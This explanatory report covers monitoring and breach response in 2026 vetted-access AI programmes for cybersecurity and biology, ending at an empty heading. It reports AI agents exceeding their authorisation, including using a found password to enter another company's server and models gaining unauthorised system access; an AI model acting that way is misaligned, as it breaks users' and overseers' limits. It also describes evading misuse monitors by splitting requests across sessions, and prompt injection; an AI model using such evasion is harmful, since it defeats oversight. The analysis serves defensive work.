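# Monitoring, logging and breach response in vetted-access programmes for dual-use AI capabilities

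## What is a vetted-access programme?

In a vetted-access programme, an AI developer gives approved people or organisations a capability, or looser safeguards, that its other users do not get. Before approving applicants, the developer checks who they are, what they want the model for, and whether they can keep the access secure. In 2026 two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), ran such programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic set up another for the life sciences. Both companies rewrote their cybersecurity rules more than once that year, so any description of those rules needs a date.

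### The same request from a defender and an attacker

These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Suppose someone asks a model to find a flaw in a program and prove that it is exploitable. A security engineer and an intruder could make this request in the same words. The engineer wants the proof to convince colleagues that the danger is real and later to check that the patch works, while the intruder wants it to break in.

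*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide for companies joining its cybersecurity programme, gives an example. To check its new access, a company asks the model to write an exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a publicly documented flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. With this access, the model may build the exploit for a local test and confirm that patched software rejects it. Without it, the model may decline and offer a defensive checking tool. OpenAI adds that a refusal alone does not prove the access is missing, because some limits remain after approval.

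The same difficulty arises in biology, where research that leads to a vaccine can look much like bioweapons work. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays *New York Times* reporting, Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose activity looked close to bioweapons work. It did not know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen.

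### Why providers restrict access

If the provider (the company that runs the model) released such a capability to everyone, attackers would have it as soon as defenders did. Making the model refuse everyone would deprive defenders of a tool they need for ordinary work.

When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, its model for the general public, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use (such as fixing a known flaw). High-risk dual use is the hardest to judge because it includes exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), which are part of security professionals' daily work. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests in this category differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A prompt seldom contains good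 evidence of either. Anthropic therefore expected to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting access to people it knew to be legitimate.

It also deliberately blocked a good deal of harmless work as a safety margin around dangerous requests. Anthropic has since reduced that margin. For Fable 5.1, which followed at the end of August 2026, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, in part because it now let the public model discover software flaws, though still not develop exploits for them. The capabilities that require vetting therefore change from one model to the next, and a user may need approval in July for something that anyone can do in September.

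Restricting access also gives developers time to build safeguards for a broader release. When Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in June 2026, it explained that a broader release needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that no developer it knew of had built them. Until they exist, developers can vet users instead. In the current generation, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approved users get that model with fewer blocks in the sensitive fields, so vetting replaces some of the filtering.

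Vetted access also has a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for the companies to control their most capable models while still selling them, and warned of a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. This is a fair objection to vetted access as a whole. It also makes what happens after admission matter more, because a security firm that loses its access may lose ground to competitors that keep theirs.

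### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the first version automated identity checks to reduce obstacles for verified users doing security work. In April, OpenAI added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders, and promised to include government agencies at every level.

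The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's overview, as of 21 November 2026, describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and it lowers the refusal rate on several general-purpose models. The newest models (Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models) keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack work, including penetration testing and exploit development. It lowers the refusal rate on Astra and its successors as well, and gives access to specialised cyber models that Blue users cannot use. On either tier, approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects.

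On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected firms prepare their defences using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released and would not sell to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (CAL-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes the programme's main control as confinement, with the model available only in secure partner and vendor environments. About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic added 150 more on 2 June, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

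Mythos 5 replaced the preview in June. In August Anthropic began offering less direct access to the model through Claude Security, its own security product. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this route and a similar one, through partner firms' tools, that would soon follow.

New applicants in cybersecurity now apply through a different scheme, whose rules are set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The scheme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026 and has had three since: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. OpenAI reserves its specialised models for the higher tier, whereas Anthropic offers the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models on every tier and varies how much the safeguards allow. So an independent bug hunter with Defense Access and an ordinary paid plan can use Mythos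 5.2, although Anthropic's product page describes it as available to vetted organisations. The people who can use it are therefore a much larger and more scattered group than the 50 partners of April.

The Decoder reported in June that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still in place. Anthropic then developed an access programme with the US government, and life scientists can now apply to use the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity likewise leaves the biology safeguards in place.

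In late November 2026 the programmes compared as follows.

| Programme and tier | Who is eligible | What it unlocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations; adults on an eligible paid plan | Fewer refusals in defensive work on models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Most safeguards; standard refusals on Astra; no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations; a few individuals by exception | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval; fewer refusals on general models, Astra included | Some refusals; authorised systems only |
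| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of flaws | Blocks on offensive work; bans common to all Anthropic tiers |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations; up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Blocks on the highest-severity techniques; common bans |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations; up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Common bans |
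| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Mythos models for defensive work | Confinement to controlled environments |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Advanced biology capabilities of Mythos | Cyber safeguards, under the plan of June 2026 |

Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent at all of its cyber tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit ordinary approval to an organisation's internal work. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval from Anthropic for each service, and may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders, and directs firms with such plans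 to a separate partner programme.

### The chain of parties

Between the provider's decision to admit someone and a command that reaches a real computer there may be several parties. In its longest form the chain runs:

provider → cloud platform → contractor → customer organisation → individual user → AI agent

The provider can admit the wrong applicant. It can also set its safeguards so loosely that they miss misuse, or so tightly that they obstruct work it has approved. Anthropic tells its members to expect some blocks on approved work. Governments can also intervene at this stage. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. In 2026, customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, until export controls were lifted and Anthropic could restore it to a set of US organisations.

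The provider's monitoring may not work when a cloud platform sells the model through its own infrastructure. The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support it. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that hold an exemption from data retention. On Google's agent platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location, so the oversight depends partly on a setting the customer controls.

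Contractors bring in people and systems that the provider may never have examined. CAL-CSIC noted that in April 2026 outsiders reached Mythos through a vendor's environment. Anthropic's current rules address one version of this problem. If a company relies on an outside firm for its red team, the testing firm itself should apply for access.

The customer organisation shares control over who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the provider approves the organisation, and an administrator there then assigns the access to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members. A careless administrator can add the wrong colleague or send customer traffic through the wrong workspace. On its two higher tiers, Anthropic limits the damage by allowing only members of the team named in the application, and by suspending every workspace's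 access if the organisation exceeds its cap on users. On its Team plans, Defense Access applies to everybody on the plan rather than to selected members.

The individual user can attack a system without permission or hand credentials to somebody else. The last link is the AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. It may work for hours under a user's credentials and take steps the user never asked for. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI advises companies to keep the first task narrow, to name the person who runs it and the person who reviews it, and to keep humans involved in high-impact findings. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the customer to carry them out.

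### Three kinds of breach

A breach can take three forms, and each has a different person, or no person, at fault.

- An admitted user misuses the access. A penetration tester with a contract to examine one company's website uses the same exploit against a rival. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak cover work with malicious intent, work without authorisation and work that exceeds the authorisation given, so a tester who means no harm can still break them by straying outside the agreed systems.
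- Someone whom the provider never admitted uses the access, for instance with a stolen key or through a contractor's systems. The legitimate holder may be a victim.
- An AI agent goes beyond what its user was authorised to do. A user asks it to test one server; the agent finds a password there and uses it to enter a server that belongs to another company.

The provider may be unable to tell the three cases apart when it discovers them, because in each it sees a run of suspicious requests under valid credentials.

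### Classifiers, logs and zero data retention

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels prompts, outputs or patterns of use as possible misuse. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, and they run during conversations. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag it for later attention. Its label is a guess about the text, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

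An abuse-monitoring log is the provider's record of prompts, outputs and data derived from them, kept to detect and investigate misuse. A request to list the machines on a network is routine, and so is a question about one old flaw, but fifty such requests in sequence may amount to an intrusion. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company keeps traffic from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days by default because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

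Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. Hospitals, banks and law firms may want it because their prompts contain other people's confidential information. Neither company automatically includes ZDR in cyber approval, though some customers have it under separate terms, and Anthropic is introducing a version that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Under Anthropic's terms, real-time classifiers still run on all ZDR traffic. But because the text is not stored, an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later cannot go back and read the conversation.

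## What can vetting settle, and what is left to oversight after entry?

In vetting, the provider uses checks at admission to predict how an applicant will behave once they have access. Post-entry oversight is everything that checks or limits users after admission. It is based on what users do: when and where they sign in, what they ask for, and what their AI agents carry out. Even a careful prediction can fail, because it rests on facts from a single day and the user may keep access for months.

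Vetting gives OpenAI good reason to believe that a company applying for Daybreak exists and does security work, and it lets OpenAI know whom to hold responsible. The company fills in a form and completes a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity-verification firm. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability itself. It can also turn some people away, such as individuals under 18. Those who get in have given their real names, which probably deters some of them from misuse.

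The provider can also compare later conduct with the customer's application. A request for an exploit means little by itself. But if the customer applied for access to test its own payment software and its requests concern a power station's control systems, the provider has a reason to ask questions. The provider can make this comparison only if it consults the application again after granting access.

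### What vetting cannot see

When credentials are stolen, someone other than the person the provider vetted is using the account. The owner may notice first, because the security setting that OpenAI requires of individual members alerts them to every login and lets them review the devices on which they are signed in. If the owner misses the alert, the provider may still detect the intruder. OpenAI's policy plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes a second layer of monitoring, after the fact, in which the company compares possible misuse with intelligence about known attackers, partly to find accounts they have taken over.

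A rogue employee passes every sign-in check because the login is their own. To catch one, somebody has to compare the employee's requests with their assigned work. The provider can do this only roughly, using the purpose stated in the application for access. The employer knows what it assigned that week, so it is often better placed to notice misuse if it can see what its staff ask the model.

An accurate application can also become out of date. A tester who qualified as a bank's employee may move to a firm that the provider would have refused, or a new owner may buy an approved company. When someone leaves, the employer can close their account. A sale is harder to handle because the same staff may keep using the same logins, so the provider needs to either require customers to report new owners or check for ownership changes itself.

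In other cases the same user moves to a different target. A tester with permission to attack a hospital's booking site might follow a connection into the systems of the company that handles the hospital's payments. The provider has usually not seen the contract between the tester and the hospital, so it cannot tell where permission ended. It could catch this if the customer listed the permitted systems in advance and someone compared that list with the addresses in the requests.

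An approved company may also pass its access on, for instance by building the model into a product, so that outsiders send requests through its account. The programme learns nothing about these outsiders by vetting the company. Limits on which projects and network addresses can use the access make this harder, and a sudden rise in the number of requests may be a sign of it.

An AI agent can exceed its instructions even when its user does nothing wrong. Reading the logs the next day may be too late, so the most useful control is one that acts before the agent does. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI was urging Daybreak users of Codex, its coding agent, to switch from full access to an "auto-review" mode. This mode checks any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block it if it seems likely to be destructive. However, a customer who ignores the advice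 leaves the agent with full access.

### OpenAI's conditions for keeping access

OpenAI requires Daybreak users to keep meeting certain conditions after approval, and these connect vetting with oversight. Some prevent breaches, while others only make it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible. The main conditions in late November 2026 were as follows.

| Condition | Who must meet it | What it prevents | What it helps to trace |
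|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Individual members | Sign-in with a stolen password or a copied passkey | Which account holder signed in |
| Single sign-on | Organisations, wherever they use Daybreak Red | Sign-in by former staff, once the employer closes their accounts | Which employee signed in |
| IP allowlisting | Organisations that reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API, by default | Use of a copied key from an unlisted network address | Which network a request came from |
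| Project controls | Organisations that use Daybreak through the API | Use of Daybreak from projects where it is off | Which project sent a request |
| Ban on customer use | All members outside the partner programme | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself, but it gives grounds for action |
| Re-verification | Individuals who lose approval over account security | Automatic return of access after a lapse | Who holds the account now |

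OpenAI tightened the rule on security keys during the year. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that individual members with access to its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on the setting from 1 June. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical keys and shortens sign-in sessions. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controls someone's email could otherwise use it to get into their ChatGPT account. A passkey stored in software was enough at first, but by 1 October existing individual members also needed at least one physical key.

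OpenAI accepts a physical key only if the passkey on it cannot leave the device, so that a thief cannot copy it. It checks this using signed information from the key about its model. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Physical keys also resist phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake login page, because a passkey made for the real site does not work on the fake one. The owner can still misuse the access or lend the key to a friend.

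The April rule was looser for organisations. They could instead attest, on their own word, that their single sign-on (the system staff use to log in to all their work tools) resisted phishing. The current onboarding guide requires companies to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. This also lets an employer cut off a departing employee's access by closing one account, though the employer decides how quickly to do so.

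Software that calls the model directly uses an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. IP allowlisting accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed, so a key leaked online is useless to most people who find it. Allowlisting does little against misuse by an employee at their desk or an agent on an approved server, because both send requests from a listed address.

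In June 2026, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work and to keep customer-facing products out of it. Now a company can run both in the same organisation and turn Daybreak on only for particular internal projects. Only an owner of the organisation can do this, even if someone else is in charge of the project. The newer arrangement is easier for customers, but a mistaken setting can do more damage than before because the restricted capability is in the same organisation as public products.

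Even in an approved project, users of some models have to ask for the looser safeguards. According to OpenAI, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, an API request gets standard safeguards unless it selects a Daybreak tier, and the corresponding switch in the Codex app is off by default. This guards against accidental use. It should also help investigators, because a request that names the tier shows that the person or program behind it asked for fewer refusals.

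The ban on serving customers, by contrast, is a rule in the terms with no enforcement mechanism of its own. Project settings and allowlists make some violations harder, but a company can still paste a client's question into an approved project. The partner programme includes consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps the access to the model and agrees the limits of each job with the client. Depending on the work, safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight. A defined scope would help with the hospital example above, because the partner would have a record of which systems were off limits. But the partner, which OpenAI has vetted, is largely responsible for judging the client.

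Re-verification comes closest to repeating the original prediction. Individuals can lose approval if they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key. Even after fixing the problem, they must verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI has also asked some members to reapply after a technical error in its verification process. A change of job, employer or career would not by itself trigger either requirement to reapply.

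OpenAI's April plan also lists reauthentication among the measures the company can take when risk increases. This is narrower than re-verification because it checks only whether the person at the keyboard still holds the credentials, not whether they should still have access. A rogue employee would easily pass reauthentication and might well pass re-verification too.

### Does stronger vetting justify lighter monitoring?

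There is a reasonable case that careful vetting reduces the need for monitoring after entry. If a provider has examined a user closely, it has less reason to expect misuse, and a larger share of its alerts about that user will be false. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where a penetration tester's legitimate work sets off alarms. Monitoring also creates a security risk for the people monitored. Their prompts may describe unrepaired weaknesses in a client's network, and keeping a copy gives attackers another place to steal that information. If the monitoring is too intrusive, careful defenders may stay away or choose a competitor that watches less. On this view, the provider should concentrate on vetting users before it gives them access, and spend its investigators' time on people it knows nothing about.

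Approval also weakens the model's safeguards. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, it said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not intend a significant increase in capability over the ordinary GPT-5.5. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue would offer GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. However, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* described the same tier as having safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work, and according to the company's troubleshooting guide, approved users can still encounter system-level blocks. It is therefore safer to call the safeguards reduced than absent, but either way the model stops less of what an admitted user asks for.

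Looser safeguards for admitted users can cancel the benefit of vetting, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one ordinary user in 1,000 tries to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 95% of them. Of a million users, 1,000 try and 50 succeed. Now suppose that only one vetted user in 10,000 tries, but the looser safeguards stop only half. Of a million vetted users, 100 try and 50 succeed. Vetted users are a tenth as likely to attempt misuse, but the same number succeed. If the restricted model is also more capable, each success may do more harm. The provider can only reduce the number of successes by vetting still more strictly, which has limits, or by catching people after entry.

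Vetting also does little to reduce account theft, and may encourage it, because an account that can produce working exploits is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. Even when the user is honest, an agent may be misaligned, meaning that the model does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in August, when it wrote that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

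OpenAI's stated policy is that vetting and monitoring should both increase as a capability becomes more powerful or more permissive. This seems right in principle, although the April plan gives no figures on how well the monitoring works. There is some case for lighter monitoring of prompt text, because it contains the confidential material. The case is much weaker for sign-in times, network addresses and usage volumes, which a provider can monitor without reading a client's secrets and which are among the best evidence of a stolen account.

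### Proposals from 2025

Researchers had worked out much of this division of labour before either company opened its cybersecurity programme. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's thinking on restricting dangerous capabilities. They proposed that a developer first decide which uses deserve access, then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use, much as universities require a protocol from scientists who do dual-use research. The developer would also check the applicant's identity and could review their past queries for signs of trouble.

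They expected oversight to continue after admission. The developer would need some way to verify that a user's queries over time matched their stated intention. It would watch for connections from high-risk countries, use well above the expected volume, and changes in account ownership. It would penalise users who tried to evade the monitoring or let unauthorised people into their accounts. It might also insist on testing a user's data before allowing them to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), since fine-tuning could otherwise add a dangerous capability unnoticed.

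Shah and colleagues described two ways to give approved users access to dual-use capabilities. In one, everybody uses the same model, and the system checks a user's permission only when they request something dual-use. In the other, approved users reach a more capable model through a separate, secured connection, and everybody else gets a model without the dual-use capabilities. The first reaches more people but depends on recognising dual-use requests correctly. Daybreak now has elements of both, because it loosens the safeguards on general models for approved users and keeps specialised cyber models separate.

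In the same year, proponents of "differential access", a strategy of deliberately giving defenders better AI tools than attackers, proposed matching controls to the danger of each capability. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders. Mature organisations that many others depend on, such as the makers of operating systems, could receive a model with minimal safeguards. The proponents still called for continual monitoring at the most restrictive level, and recognised that such defenders are also valuable targets for hostile states.

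Their most useful addition is a limit on how long access lasts. Access could require regular revalidation, or it could end when the user finishes a particular task, such as finding and repairing the flaws in one piece of software. An expiry date deals with some of what vetting misses, even if no one detects it. If a tester's approval lasts only for a three-month project, it matters less if they change jobs in the fourth month. The drawback is that people with continuing work have to keep applying. The proponents also suggested that an independent body could run the admissions, partly because a developer might have to judge an applicant that competes with it.

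### How banks divide the same work

Shah and colleagues drew several of their ideas from finance, where the separation between entry checks and later scrutiny is well established. Under American law, a bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows a new customer's true identity. It asks for proof such as a government document and checks whether the person appears on lists of known or suspected terrorists. For higher-risk customers, it carries out enhanced due diligence, which may include tracing everybody who ultimately owns a company or searching the news for links to crime.

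The bank must still monitor transactions and report any anomalies it finds, even for customers it has correctly identified. A passport check confirms who is opening the account, but the bank cannot tell from it whether that person will start laundering money two years later.

Bank reporting also shows how people adapt to oversight. American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts or spread it across several banks. Lawmakers then made the splitting itself a crime. Attackers can likewise split a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. A rule against evading the monitoring, like the one Shah and colleagues proposed, lets the provider act on the evasion even if it cannot prove what the user was trying to build.

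The comparison has limits. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a regulator can set a threshold in dollars, but a prompt has no comparable unit. Unusual activity is also less suspicious in security work than in a bank account. When someone publishes a serious flaw in widely used software, thousands of defenders may ask about it that afternoon, and a system that looked only for sudden increases would flag them all. Shah and colleagues noted that a provider might have to prohibit VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, before it could trust a user's apparent location. Such a ban would affect the many security staff who use VPNs every day.

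The law also requires banks to carry out both duties, and they report what they find to the authorities. OpenAI wrote Daybreak's conditions itself and can change them when it likes, as it did when it stopped accepting software passkeys as sufficient within months of announcing that it would.

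## How can misuse be detected when permitted and forbidden work look alike?

An approved tester and an intruder may write the same text, so providers combine several layers of monitoring. The layers draw on different evidence, from a single request to an account's whole history.

Three measures help compare the layers. Recall is the share of real misuse that a detector catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real misuse, so an investigator can use it to judge how far to trust an alert.

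### Checks on a single request

The fastest check is a classifier that reads a single prompt or the model's answer to it. It works best when the request is plainly harmful, such as a request for ransomware. Most traffic has nothing to do with hacking or biology, so a provider can save computation by screening in stages. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes this setup in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model, trained to apply the safety policy, decides whether to block the answer. On the Sol and Terra versions, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes. If the system detects signs in them that harmful content is coming, it pauses the answer until a separate check finishes.

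*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested another staged design against people who tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. The design also used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that judged each exchange in full. These results are encouraging for questions that the provider wants to refuse to everyone, but in cybersecurity the provider has promised to answer some users.

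In its GPT-5.6 system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards), OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that they can cause friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show what share of misuse still gets through or what share of harmless work the safeguards block.

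Few people have any reason to ask for an "exploit" or a "payload", so these words are useful warning signs in general traffic. But a vetted penetration tester may use them in every message, and so sets off these checks during ordinary work.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured AI models' refusals across 2,390 real prompts, all written by American students defending live systems against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts outright, including 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none about reading logs, which involves little attack vocabulary. Prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the student said they were on the defending team.

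These percentages do not carry over directly to monitoring a professional security team, because Campbell counted refusals, not monitoring alerts, and the users were students in a competition. The last result still matters for vetted access, where the provider has already checked who the user is and does not need to rely on such a statement.

### Checks across a session

A monitor that reads the whole session can catch a harmful project whose separate steps look innocent. It can also take account of earlier messages that make a later request less suspicious. However, it has to identify when the work has become harmful, and researchers have found that monitors are much worse at this than at recognising harmful sessions overall.

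In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. In some records, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In others, the user is innocent, but the agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email. This attack, called prompt injection, could affect an admitted user who has followed every rule.

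The researchers allowed each monitor a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Within that limit, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up projects. The researchers then counted an alarm only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. By this measure, the best monitor succeeded in about half of cases and some in only 14%.

In one of their examples, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 is in time to prevent the theft. An alarm at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 interrupts work that has not yet become harmful.

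Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps. This is a problem for vetted testers, whose authorised work includes the same preparation. For example, a tester running a phishing exercise for their employer also has to draft the phishing email.

Most of the models used as monitors also flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which the agent refused as soon as the work would have turned harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider investigating a user might disagree, since a refused attempt can be evidence of what the user wanted. But such an alert does not prove that the user obtained anything.

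These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and other models, not people, labelled where the harm began in the split-up projects. The researchers also warn that the benchmark does not show how the monitors would perform against someone trying to evade them.

### Correlation across sessions and accounts

An agent usually starts a new session with no record of the last one, while the user keeps everything the agent produced. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They gave nine models two harmful projects in three forms, with 20 runs of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when the whole project arrived in one prompt, 26% when it came in successive messages, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. The last approach succeeded much more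 often against some models than others.

The Magnet detector tracks what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. For phishing, these might include a page that captures passwords, a convincing email and a way to host the page. After each session, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds these components to an inventory for that user and raises an alarm when the inventory holds enough of them.

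On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately was usually right when it raised an alarm (96.2% precision), but it missed more than half of the attacks (44.6% recall). Magnet, which pools a user's sessions, raised recall to 75.0%, and its other published scores imply a precision of about 95%. At least on this test set, pooling caught many more attacks with little loss of precision.

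Magnet ignores what users say about their intentions because they can easily lie. This is a problem with admitted users, who may have permission to assemble the parts of an attack. A red team running an authorised phishing exercise will collect the password page, the email and the hosting, so Magnet would be expected to flag it. The provider needs other evidence to establish whether a user is allowed to have these parts.

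Isak and Dressman tracked activity under one user ID and assumed that the attacker would not spread it over several accounts. They suggest connecting accounts through things that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices and network addresses. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that considered many separate conversations together, and found that it reduced misuse but that attackers could often still evade it by splitting up their requests.

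Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of what the company hopes to find in the traffic it keeps. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past sessions for requests that share a hidden goal, but only as a way to choose cases for review. It also notes that nobody outside the providers can establish how common such attacks are, because the evidence is in private production logs.

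### Account anomalies and the providers' threat reports

Sign-in locations, devices and request volumes can reveal a stolen account without anyone reading its prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The company says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

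This layer misses both the rogue employee and an intruder who keeps to the account owner's habits. It also produces false alarms about honest testers, who travel to clients' offices, connect through unfamiliar networks and may send thousands of requests in the week a contract starts.

The biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how account signals can help when the topic alone is not enough to tell permitted work from forbidden work. According to Tom's Guide, one researcher asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. The researchers hid where they were connecting from and obscured the purpose of their work, and in one case Anthropic found an automatically generated account. Anthropic did not know what the researchers intended, but it closed the accounts because they combined sensitive research with concealment.

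Concealment seems a reasonable basis for action, since a user can explain an unusual topic more easily than a false location. It should be even stronger evidence of misuse in a vetted programme, whose members have already given their names and purposes. The provider still has to distinguish concealment from ordinary security practice.

Providers' threat reports describe similar cases of misuse. Isak and Dressman cite reports from Anthropic (August 2025), OpenAI (2026) and the security company Gambit Security as evidence that attackers already spread their work over several accounts, sessions or models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to exploit stolen passwords. In such a case, each company may hold only part of the evidence.

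Threat reports show that monitoring finds real misuse, but they are poor evidence of what share it finds, because they cover only the cases that providers caught and chose to publish. Outsiders cannot calculate that share without knowing how many cases the providers missed.

### Supervision of agents' actions

A monitor can check an agent's actions, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, as well as the conversation around them. Checking actions matters most when the user has done nothing wrong but the agent oversteps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, though it did so rarely. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

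Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judged the conversation with monitors that judged the agent's actions. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a harmful session as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that read everything and judged the overall intent scored 0.52 on prompt injection. When the researchers told it to rate the agent's current action instead, it scored 0.985. The change barely lowered its score on split-up projects.

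An agent can complete a harmful act too quickly for a human reviewer to step in. In half of the prompt-injection cases, at most two messages passed between the agent committing to the act and completing it. The control therefore has to be automatic, like the auto-review mode in OpenAI's Codex.

Supervision also depends on what the provider can observe. If the model writes a script and the customer runs it on a private machine, the provider may have no record of what the script did. Even when the provider can see an action, the action can be as ambiguous as the request that led to it.

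### Human review

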